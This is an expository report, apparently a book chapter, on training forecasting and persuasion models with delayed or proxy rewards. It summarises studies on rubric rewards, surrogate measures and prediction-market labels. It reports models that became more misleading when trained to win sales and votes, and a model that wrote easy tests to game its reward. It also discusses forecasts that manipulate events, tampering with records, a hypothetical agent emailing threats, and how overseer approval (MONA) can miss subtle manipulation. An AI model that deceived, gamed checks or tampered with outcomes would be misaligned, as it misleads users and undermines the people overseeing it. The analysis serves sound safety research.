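The remedy also works for forecasting models. A model that is allowed to skip questions can improve its average Brier score by answering only the easy ones. If it forecasts the true probability, its expected score is 0.09 when that probability is 90% and 0.25 when it is 50%. If the developer enters a forecast of 50% for every skipped question, skipping no longer helps.

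### Winning customers with false claims

A sale is a realized outcome for the seller, but the buyer has not yet used the product, so the decision to buy is closer to a foresight rating of the sales pitch. A model trained on sales can therefore learn to mislead buyers, as the shopping chatbots did when they were trained on satisfaction ratings.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this in simulated contests for customers, votes and attention on social media. The sales contest worked as follows:

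1. A small language model, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two pitches from one product's description on Amazon.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different personalities, read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.
3. The model trained on the pitch that most of them preferred. In a version called text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' written thoughts.

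For the other contests, the models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. GPT-4o then checked messages on new subjects for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results with text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no gain.

| Contest | Model | Win rate | Misleading messages before training | After |
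|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where the share of misleading posts almost tripled. Llama made about three more misleading sales pitches per 1,000, which could easily be chance. Its social media posts won more contests and became more accurate, so competition for an audience does not always reward falsehood. The paper's abstract makes the sales result look stronger than it is by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%.

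Llama's greater persuasiveness carried over to people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

A win rate measures success against a rival, so it can't rise for everyone. If two sellers both train their models this way, each should end up back near 50%, and the customers will read more misleading pitches than before. Neither seller can safely stop on its own, because its honest pitches would then compete against more persuasive ones. A developer who looks only at one seller's sales would count the training as a success.

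### What a click leaves out

Meta used recorded clicks to train AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They paired versions of old advertisements that had the same image and audience but different text. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as the better one. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train AdLlama. A length penalty kept the suggestions from growing too long.

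For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 13%. Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. This test is much stronger evidence of a real effect than a contest judged by simulated customers, because the clicks came from people using Facebook as they normally would.

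But advertisers usually want purchases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases and explain that purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, a developer would need about 50 times as many ad views to measure a given percentage change in purchases as precisely as the same change in clicks.

Here is how the two could diverge, with invented purchase rates:

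| Per 10,000 views | Clicks | Share of clickers who buy | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 310 | 2.0% | 6.2 |
| New text | 330 | 1.8% | 5.9 |

Text that makes an offer sound better than it is will attract people who leave once they see the price. Even with a 6.7% gain in clicks, purchases fall if the share of clickers who buy drops by more than about 6%. The published results cover only clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so they don't show whether purchases fell. Purchases would be a better measure but would still omit returned goods and disappointed customers.

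Advertisers also compete for clicks, so a click on one advertisement may replace a click on another. A comparison between advertisers doesn't measure whether people clicked more overall, and some of the 6.7% gain could disappear once every advertiser has the same model.

Advertisers provide one safeguard, since they must approve each text before it runs. They know their products and lose money on clicks that don't lead to sales. Jiang and colleagues suggest weighting clicks by how likely an advertiser is to select the text, which would bring advertisers' judgment into the reward. This would protect advertisers better than customers, because advertisers benefit from exaggerations that sell the product.

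### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose a widely followed model publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. Depositors read the forecast, and some withdraw their money. In the extreme case, the chance of failure becomes exactly the published forecast, p. The forecast is then always correct, and its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which comes entirely from outcome noise.

| Published chance of failure | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
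|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the extreme ones score much better. Forecasts of 5% and 95% score equally well, so training on this score could push the model toward either saving the bank or ruining it.

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define a fixed point as a forecast that still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. In the bank example every forecast is a fixed point, but influence is usually weaker than that. Suppose instead that the true chance after publication is

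q = 0.4 + 0.4p

The only fixed point is about 67%, because 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.67 ≈ 0.67. Publishing it gives an expected Brier score of 0.222. Publishing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and gives an expected score of

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20

The exaggerated forecast scores better even though the forecaster knows it is wrong. It is slightly less accurate, but it makes the event more predictable, which improves the score by more than the lost accuracy worsens it. With a weaker influence, q = 0.6 + 0.1p, the fixed point is again 67% and the best-scoring forecast is about 69%, so the forecaster has almost no incentive to exaggerate.

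Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the forecasts with the best expected score generally misstate the forecaster's beliefs. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world. These results are consistent with the earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty, because that proof held q constant while p varied. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956.

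Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a developer can design a different score under which the best forecast is as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that no such score exists for questions with more than two possible outcomes, such as which of four candidates will win.

Another solution is to treat the observed outcomes as fixed in each round of training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the term performative stability for a model that remains the best fit to the outcomes its own use produces. Repeated retraining can produce such a model. In the example with q = 0.4 + 0.4p, if the model publishes 50%, the event happens 60% of the time. After retraining on those outcomes, the model publishes 60%, and the event happens 64% of the time. The next forecast is 64%, which leads to a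 rate of 65.6%, and so on toward 67%. Each round corrects the forecast for the outcomes already observed and gives the model no credit for having changed them.

Whether a forecasting model learns to exploit its influence depends on how the developer trains it. Replaying past events avoids this risk because a new forecast can't change them. GRPO gives some protection even with live events if it scores a group of unpublished forecasts against one outcome, because an influence that affects every forecast in the group favors none of them. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes one forecast per event and reinforces the ones that scored well. Choosing among several public forecasters by their track records creates the same incentive, even without training.

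### Tampering with the record

A bet on the temperature depends on a thermometer, and someone may be able to influence its reading without changing the weather. According to Euronews (2026), Polymarket reportedly settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport. On 6 April 2026, that sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes, and one user who had bet on unusual warmth made almost €30,000.

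A second temperature jump followed on 15 April. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 on a high temperature that day and made a $21,398 profit. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The French weather service inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that bets on the two days totaled roughly $1.4 million. Police were still investigating when these reports appeared, and the popular theory that someone had used a hair dryer was a rumor.

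One person's edit can change some records. In November 2025, a live map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance into Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a Polymarket bet on the city's capture resolved based on the map, and that the advance then disappeared from it. The Institute for the Study of War, the Washington think tank that makes the map, called the edit unauthorized, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025). The timing suggests a connection with the bets but doesn't prove one. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says that it now marks the map as provisional while staff are changing it.

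Bettors have also pressured a reporter to change his story. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, wrote in March 2026 that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. The report affected a bet on whether Iran would strike Israel on 10 March. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats from people who wanted him to rewrite the report. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one message that gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

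The bettors in these cases were presumably people, but the records they targeted are of the kind that developers use to train forecasting models. FutureWorld's questions about the next day's temperature in Dallas are close relatives of the Paris bets. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the temperature will really pass a threshold, and a 10% chance that someone will heat the sensor if it doesn't. The chance that the record shows a "yes" is then

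0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 12%

A model that forecasts 2% is right about the weather but will score worse than one that forecasts 12%. Training on the record teaches a model to predict tampering. A model that can also send messages or edit web pages might learn to tamper with the record.

Using several sources makes tampering harder. If three stations report 18°C, 18.5°C and 22°C, the median is 18.5°C, and heating the third station further does not change it. NPR reports that Polymarket responded to the Paris case by switching to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. That still leaves a single device to protect. A developer who only needs training labels has more freedom than a betting market, and can wait several days for corrections, compare independent sources and discard any question on which the sources disagree. Discarding many questions, though, would again make the remaining sample less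 representative.

### Keeping human foresight in the reward

More careful measurement can't prevent every kind of manipulation, since a model may find one that its developers did not anticipate. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose a different defense, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that limits which rewards an action can earn.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by all the rewards that follow it, so an action that earns nothing now can receive credit for a reward many steps later. With MONA, training considers only

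immediate reward + approval

Here, approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The optimization is myopic (short-sighted) because it excludes later rewards, but the overseer still thinks ahead when giving approval.

Suppose a hypothetical trading agent can send emails and holds 1,000 contracts, each of which pays $1 if a newspaper confirms a missile strike. An email that pressures the reporter raises the chance of confirmation from 5% to 20%, which is worth $150 on average. Ordinary training credits the email with that later payout and makes similar emails more likely. With MONA, the email earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who reads a threatening email will disapprove of it.

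The method can work even when the overseer fails to recognize the plan. If the pressure is subtle enough for the email to look harmless, the overseer gives it the same approval as a harmless one, so training does not favor it. An overseer who only tried to catch and punish bad emails would have to spot this one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in several settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to earn its reward by writing tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the model's only reward for the tests was the overseer's approval, so it gained no later benefit from making them easy and did not learn to do so.

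MONA's drawback is that the model can't learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer sees its value. Suppose the trading agent discovers that reading a weather station's maintenance log improves its forecasts. Ordinary training would reinforce the habit because it leads to better results. If the overseer thinks the log is a waste of time, MONA will train the agent to stop reading it. The loss in performance depends on how far ahead the overseer can judge, and it should be largest on tasks where a model could surpass its overseers.

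Critics can also object that approval is a foresight rating and brings back the raters' errors, such as their preference for confident explanations. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this, describing the method as exchanging reward hacking over many steps for reward hacking within a single step, which they consider easier to address. That is plausible for a threatening email, because the overseer can see what is wrong with it, but much less so for a probability, which no overseer can check from the text alone.

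Updating the overseer with outcomes would improve such judgments but could weaken the protection. If the overseer learns that certain harmless-looking emails tend to precede large profits and starts to approve of them, the reward again depends on the later payout. The overseer has to understand why an action led to a good result before approving more actions like it.

The eventual outcome of a slow forecast is a later reward, so a strict version of the method would discard the best evidence about calibration. The case for approval is strongest for actions that could affect the event or its record, such as sending messages, placing large trades or publishing the forecast. A forecast that stays private until the event resolves can't affect either, so a developer can score it against the outcome.

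## What can stand in for an outcome that has not arrived?

A developer who keeps a forecast private until the event resolves still has to wait to score the forecast. During the wait, the model gets fewer updates, and each update is based on forecasts that an older version made. The world may also have changed by then, and the cases that resolve first are rarely typical of the rest.

### What delay costs

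Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, measured the cost of delay as regret, the total reward a learner misses compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. Let f(n) be an upper limit on regret over n predictions when feedback is immediate. With delay, their method keeps expected regret below

(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

where G is the expected maximum number of predictions awaiting feedback at any one time. The method runs several copies of the learner. While one copy waits for its feedback, another makes the next prediction. With one forecast a day and a delay of 180 days, it needs 181 copies, and each learns from only one forecast in 181. If f(n) is √n, the limit over 1,000 days rises from about 32 to about 425.

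This formula allows the world to change in any way at all. If outcomes keep following the same probabilities, delay only adds a fixed amount:

regret without delay + sum of (Δᵢ × Gᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of choices of option i awaiting feedback. With two options that differ by 0.01, a 180-day delay adds at most 1.8, however long the learner continues. Old feedback is still useful if the underlying probabilities haven't changed. These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues had matching lower limits only for problems where the learner finds out what every option would have earned.

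Online advertising changes constantly as campaigns start and stop. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage.

The result for a stable world also assumes that the length of the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is often false in forecasting. Suppose a developer asks whether each of 100 companies will announce a merger within six months. Thirty of them will, at evenly spread times. A question resolves to "yes" on the day of the announcement, but to "no" only at the end of the six months. After one month, about five questions have resolved, all to "yes". A model trained on those five would learn that mergers are certain. Counting the other 95 as "no" would put the rate at 5%, when it is actually 30%.

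### Sales that have not happened yet

Advertisers have the same problem with customers who click today and buy weeks later. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a second model that predicts the delay. Let p be the chance that a click ever leads to a sale, and let 1/λ be the average delay of the sales that do happen. If delays follow an exponential distribution, the chance of seeing no sale within a days is

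1 − p + p × e^(−λa)

The first part, 1 − p, covers people who will never buy, and the rest covers people who will buy later. The chance that a sale is still to come is therefore

p × e^(−λa) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λa))

With p = 20% and an average delay of ten days, this gives:

| Days since the click, with no sale | Chance that a sale is still to come |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 30 | 1% |

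After two days, the missing sale is only weak evidence that there will be no sale, so it should hardly change the model. After 30 days, it is almost as informative as a "no". The developer fits p and λ together, then keeps only the model for p.

Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, point out that the method is slow to compute and assumes, among other things, that the chance of a sale stays fixed over time and that nearly all sales happen within a known window, such as 30 days. Ignoring the delay and waiting it out are both poor alternatives. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, used in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), just over 58.7% of sales came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete labels would leave a model badly out of date.

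Twitter's system avoids modeling the delay by recording every ad view as "no click" at once and adding a second record if a click follows. When the true click rate is p, each view produces 1 + p records on average, of which p are clicks. The share of clicks in the records is b = p/(1 + p), so the developer can recover the true rate as p = b/(1 − b). For example, a true rate of 20% appears as 16.7% before correction. Ktena and colleagues compared several ways to correct for the false "no click" records. In live tests, their best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than training without a correction. Chapelle's method did best with a simple model on public data, but all the newer corrections beat it with a neural network on Twitter's own data.

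A hospital could treat its scans similarly, since two years without a cancer diagnosis is better evidence of health than two months. But an election gives no partial result, so for the first five months of a six-month wait, the developer has nothing to correct and needs another signal in place of the outcome.

### Market prices as labels

A prediction market supplies a probability long before the event. Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, gave each model a short news summary for every question, and treated the current price as the right answer. For a price m and a forecast p, the loss was the cross-entropy,

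−[m × ln(p) + (1 − m) × ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals m. Each model saw every question once, and the last 128 served as the test.

| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | – |

Answering 50% to every question gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the prices are. All three small models started with a higher loss than that, and much of their gain may therefore have come from giving fewer extreme answers. Four of the 512 summaries contained the market price or something close to it. Levy calculated that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, but that figure is an average over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 test questions, the limit would be about 0.16, which is still smaller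 than the trained models' lead over Claude.

The larger models were no better than the smallest one. Levy attributes this to the summaries, which gave every model the same limited information. In one example, the summary wrongly indicated that a ceasefire market had already resolved to "yes", and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. The loss also has a minimum above zero, because even a perfect copy of a 90% price has a loss of 0.33.

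Levy had first tried training on the outcomes of resolved questions, using old versions of Wikipedia articles for information. Those models ended up answering 50% to everything. These results don't clearly show that prices are better than outcomes for training, because the two experiments used different questions and different information. Both also used standard GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation distorts training on outcomes much more than on prices. With a fixed price as the label, the forecast nearest the price always gets the highest reward, so the division changes the size of the update but not which forecast it favors.

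The test measured agreement with prices, and a model that agrees perfectly can only be as accurate as the market and can't make money trading against it. A weak model can still improve a lot by copying the market, but the strongest systems are already almost as accurate and have little left to gain. A model trained on many prices may smooth out random errors in individual ones, but if traders regularly overprice unlikely events, the model will learn to do so too. Some questions also have no market price, such as whether the shadow on one patient's scan is cancer.

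### A forecaster's own later forecasts

Without a market, a developer can use the model's own later forecasts, which draw on more evidence. Temporal-difference learning moves each forecast part of the way toward the next one:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (next forecast − old forecast)

Only the last forecast moves toward the outcome itself. Suppose a model forecasts an election three times, the candidate loses, and α is 0.1.

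| Time before the election | Forecast | After learning from the outcome | After temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 50% | 45% | 51% |
| Three months | 60% | 54% | 62% |
| One week | 80% | 72% | 72% |

Temporal-difference learning can make the first update after three months instead of six. It also raises the two earlier forecasts even though the candidate lost. Raising them is right if 80% was a good forecast and the loss was bad luck. If 80% was much too high, the update has spread the error to the earlier forecasts, and correcting them will take time. At the next similar election, the three-month forecast will move toward 72% instead of 80%.

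The main advantage of using later forecasts in place of outcomes is lower noise. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 50% six months before an election, and three months later it will be either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. The later chance differs from the earlier one by 0.1, while the outcome, coded 0 or 1, differs from it by 0.5. If the later forecasts are accurate, averaging outcomes would take 25 times as many elections to reach the same precision as averaging those forecasts.

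In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) proved for special cases that the method converges on the best predictions. He also argued that for most real prediction problems it is more accurate than conventional learning and needs less memory and computation. A setting called λ controls how much each change in the forecast affects earlier forecasts. At λ = 0, a change affects only the forecast just before it, as in the table. At λ = 1, it affects all earlier forecasts fully, and the total adjustment to each forecast is the same as if it had been learned from the outcome. For the first forecast, the changes add up to (0.6 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.8) = −0.5, which is the outcome minus that forecast.

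Training still has to use the final outcome. A model that always answers 50% agrees perfectly with its own later forecasts, so rewarding only that agreement would teach it never to change its forecast.

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, a system that forecasts the same open question several times. Milkyway compares its notes from each forecast to find factors it missed, sources it should have checked, and places where it was too confident. It then writes short instructions for its next forecast, without changing the model's parameters. When the question resolves, it checks the instructions against the outcome.

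To isolate the effect of the instructions, Wei and colleagues compared three versions of the system on questions from the FutureWorld benchmark. One kept no memory between visits, one kept free-form notes, and one kept Milkyway's structured instructions. The table shows how many points each version's score rose from four days before resolution to one day before.

| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Structured instructions |
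|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | +3.7 | – | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | +4.5 | – | +15.5 |

Forecasts made with the instructions did better in all four comparisons, but the samples are small and three of the comparisons concern the same day. The paper's example is also weaker than it looks. Milkyway had to forecast a measure of migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the answer was 4.48. Its forecasts over four days were 35.20, 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, while the versions without structured instructions ended near 27 because they were using the wrong statistic. But the instructions could not take effect before the third visit, so they can't have caused the drop from 35.20 to 5.46. At most, they kept the system from going back to the wrong statistic. To replace training on outcomes,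 instructions from one question would have to help with others, and Wei and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

### Other people's forecasts

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, showed how to score a forecast immediately by using a proxy in place of the outcome. The proxy could be the average forecast of other people. With a proxy y, the Brier score becomes (p − y)². If the proxy is right on average, so that its expected value is the true chance q, the expected score is

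(p − q)² + variance of y

The forecaster does best by reporting q, as with the ordinary Brier score. The two scores differ in the second term, which is q(1 − q) for an outcome and usually much smaller for an average of forecasts.

Take the earlier forecasters A and B, who say 0.7 and 0.6 when the true chance is always 0.7. A's lead on one question is

(0.6 − y)² − (0.7 − y)² = 0.2y − 0.13

If the proxy varies independently around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected lead over B reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors after about 15 questions, compared with 320 for outcomes. But the lead disappears if the crowd's average is 0.65 instead of 0.7, and B leads if it is 0.62.

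Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with outcome-based scores when there were few questions. This fits the arithmetic, because noise in the outcomes then matters more than the crowd's bias.

Some questions never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. For these, Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that forecasters be rewarded for predicting the median forecast of another capable group, whose members are trying to predict the first group's forecasts in return. The hope is that both groups will converge on the truth because it is the easiest answer for them to coordinate on. On questions that could be checked, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded based on the outcome. Skilled forecasters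 also used the method to estimate how pandemic policies would affect deaths.

Two groups can also agree on a wrong answer. If both know a widely quoted official estimate, repeating it is safer than correcting it. A forecaster who has good private evidence for 90%, but expects the other group to say 70%, scores better by saying 70%. The risk is greater with language models, which learn from much of the same text and may be versions of the same model. Two of them trained to predict each other could agree more closely over time without becoming more accurate.

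### Earlier measurements

In medicine and social policy, the usual stand-in is a surrogate, an earlier measurement used in place of a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements into one prediction. The method uses two groups of people:

1. In older records, where the long-term outcome is known, the researcher learns to predict it from early measurements.
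2. In a new experiment, where only the early measurements are known, the researcher applies that prediction to everyone.
3. The average difference in predictions between the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-term effect.

For example, if a program raises early employment by ten percentage points, the older records can be used to estimate its long-term effect. If each additional point of early employment in those records was associated with half a point of long-term employment, the estimate is five points.

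The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once we have the early measurements, knowing whether someone received the treatment does not help predict the outcome. This requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through those measurements. The older records must also be comparable, meaning that the same early measurements predict the same long-term results in those records as in the current study.

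Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program from the 1980s. In Riverside, random assignment made 4,405 welfare recipients eligible for the program and 1,040 ineligible. Over nine years, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to reproduce this result using only Riverside's early data and the records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

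| Early data used | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the effect observed up to then was almost twice as large because the program's benefits later faded. Companies use a simpler stand-in that *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes as an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. Here, it would also have overestimated the long-run effect.

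Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions because they had the long-term results. To test surrogacy, they compared Riverside participants with the same background and the same 18-month record. Those in the program differed from the others by only 0.4 points in long-term employment, which is well within chance. With only three months of data, the difference was 5.2 points. The comparability assumption held less well, since Riverside participants ended up about 1.1 points below people with the same early records at the other sites, more than chance would explain. The index estimate was still close to the actual effect, but a larger mismatch could have made it inaccurate. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

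The choice of stand-in also affects the policy that results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) examined how a newspaper should target discounts to subscribers to maximize revenue over 18 months. It found that after the first month, the surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Policies that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

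A surrogate can also improve while the outcome gets worse. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats had already decreased on one of the drugs. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

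The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were the surrogate, but they also affected the heart in another way that made death more likely. This breaks the surrogacy assumption. A policy rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and more heartbeat data would have made it more confident.

A surrogate can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through that surrogate. Loyal subscribers to a website tend to read more and stay longer, so old records will strongly link reading with staying. If the site sends everyone more alerts, reading may rise without any gain in loyalty, and an index built from those records will overestimate the benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden common causes like loyalty can lead to the surrogate paradox,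 in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

### Checking a stand-in against the outcomes that do arrive

The developer should check prices, later forecasts, other people's forecasts and early measurements against outcomes as they arrive. If events have a true chance of about 70%, a stand-in that runs ten percentage points too high will be off by 1.96 standard errors after about 80 independent outcomes, and one that runs five points too high after about 320. The first outcomes to arrive come from the fastest cases, so the developer should also choose some cases at random and follow them to the end.

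A good result from checking a stand-in applies only to the policy that produced the cases. In the shopping test, customers' first ratings predicted their true utility with one chatbot but not with the other, which had trained on ratings of that kind. The surrogacy test that Athey and colleagues used can detect such a change. The developer compares outcomes before and after an update among cases with the same stand-in value. If the newer cases turn out worse, the updated policy is raising the stand-in in a way that doesn't improve the outcome. In the heart trial, a check on untreated patients would have confirmed that irregular beats predict death, but only the deaths among treated patients showed that suppressing the beats did not prevent it.

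## How can ratings and outcomes be combined?

Market prices, later forecasts and early measurements estimate how an event will turn out. A judge can also rate the reasoning behind a model's forecast without having a view on what will happen. Once the outcomes are known, a developer can use them to check whether well-rated reasoning leads to better forecasts, to correct the ratings, or to provide a second reward.

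### Rating the reasoning alone

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used only ratings of reasoning as the reward for a forecasting model, DeepForecaster. The model searches the web in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes a notebook listing its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and what to look up next. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook.

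Another language model, GLM-5.2, judges each stage without knowing the outcome. It uses a rubric with five parts:

- **Search:** whether the searches look for information that could change the forecast, and stop when new results add little.
- **Evidence:** whether the sources are reliable, current and independent of each other.
- **Inference:** whether the model separates facts from assumptions and considers how the event could go the other way.
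- **Probability:** whether the evidence justifies the stated probability and any change in it.
- **History:** whether the notebook is accurate and keeps the evidence on both sides.

Each part has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Dividing a part's total by 6 gives a score between 0 and 1, and the reward for the stage is the average of the five parts' scores. But if the judge finds a serious violation, such as an invented fact or a false notebook entry, the reward is −1 regardless of the scores.

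This penalty can deter fabrication even if the judge misses most of it. Suppose an invented source would raise a stage's score from 0.7 to 0.9, and the judge detects it with probability c. The expected reward for inventing the source is

0.9 × (1 − c) − c = 0.9 − 1.9c

which is below 0.7 once c exceeds about 11%. The judge has to catch the invention in the stage where it happens, though. Because the raw sources are gone by the next stage, the judge has instructions to accept notebook entries from earlier stages as valid.

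One of the paper's examples shows the kind of work the rubric should encourage. The question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week. The model found a reported high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%. It then read that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted, saw that the market price favored "no", and lowered its forecast to 45%. The share price did not reach $188 in time.

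### How much noise a rubric could remove

Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal rubric would give a less noisy reward than the outcome. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, and a model's last stage of research ends with an honest and correct forecast of 70%. That stage raises the expected reward from −0.23 to −0.21, so it is worth 0.02. The table compares the credit the stage would get from each signal.

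| Outcome | Chance | Credit from the outcome | Credit from an ideal rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | −0.09 + 0.23 = +0.14 | +0.02 |
| The event does not happen | 30% | −0.49 + 0.23 = −0.26 | +0.02 |

The outcome gives the right credit on average, since 0.7 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.02, but with a standard deviation of 0.18. The ideal rubric gives the right credit every time. In general, its score for a stage is

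expected final reward after the stage − expected final reward before it

The theorem states that training on this score moves the model in the same direction, on average, as training on outcomes. Updates based on the score vary less because the score leaves out whatever happens after the stage.

The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning that its score equals this change in expected reward, but nothing in the five-part rubric ensures that. For example, the judge can give a high score to a careful search that finds nothing new, even though the expected reward has not risen.

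According to Chai and colleagues, an imperfect rubric keeps its advantage if its typical error is less than the difference between the standard deviations of the two signals, which is about 0.18 in the example. They don't report their rubric's error. The condition also applies only to a single update. If a rubric always overrates one kind of reasoning by 0.05, outcomes give more accurate credit after about (0.18 / 0.05)² ≈ 13 comparable cases.

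### DeepForecaster's results

The starting model was Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters. It first learned to use the notebook by imitating examples from 1,646 questions. A judge checked the examples for invented or contradictory claims, but the researchers kept them whether or not the final forecast was right. The researchers then trained the model on the rubric with 680 questions, using either PPO or GRPO. Both tests used questions that resolved after training ended. Polymarket-Sim is the researchers' own collection of Polymarket questions, mostly about the next few days.

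| Forecaster | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket-Sim (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 |
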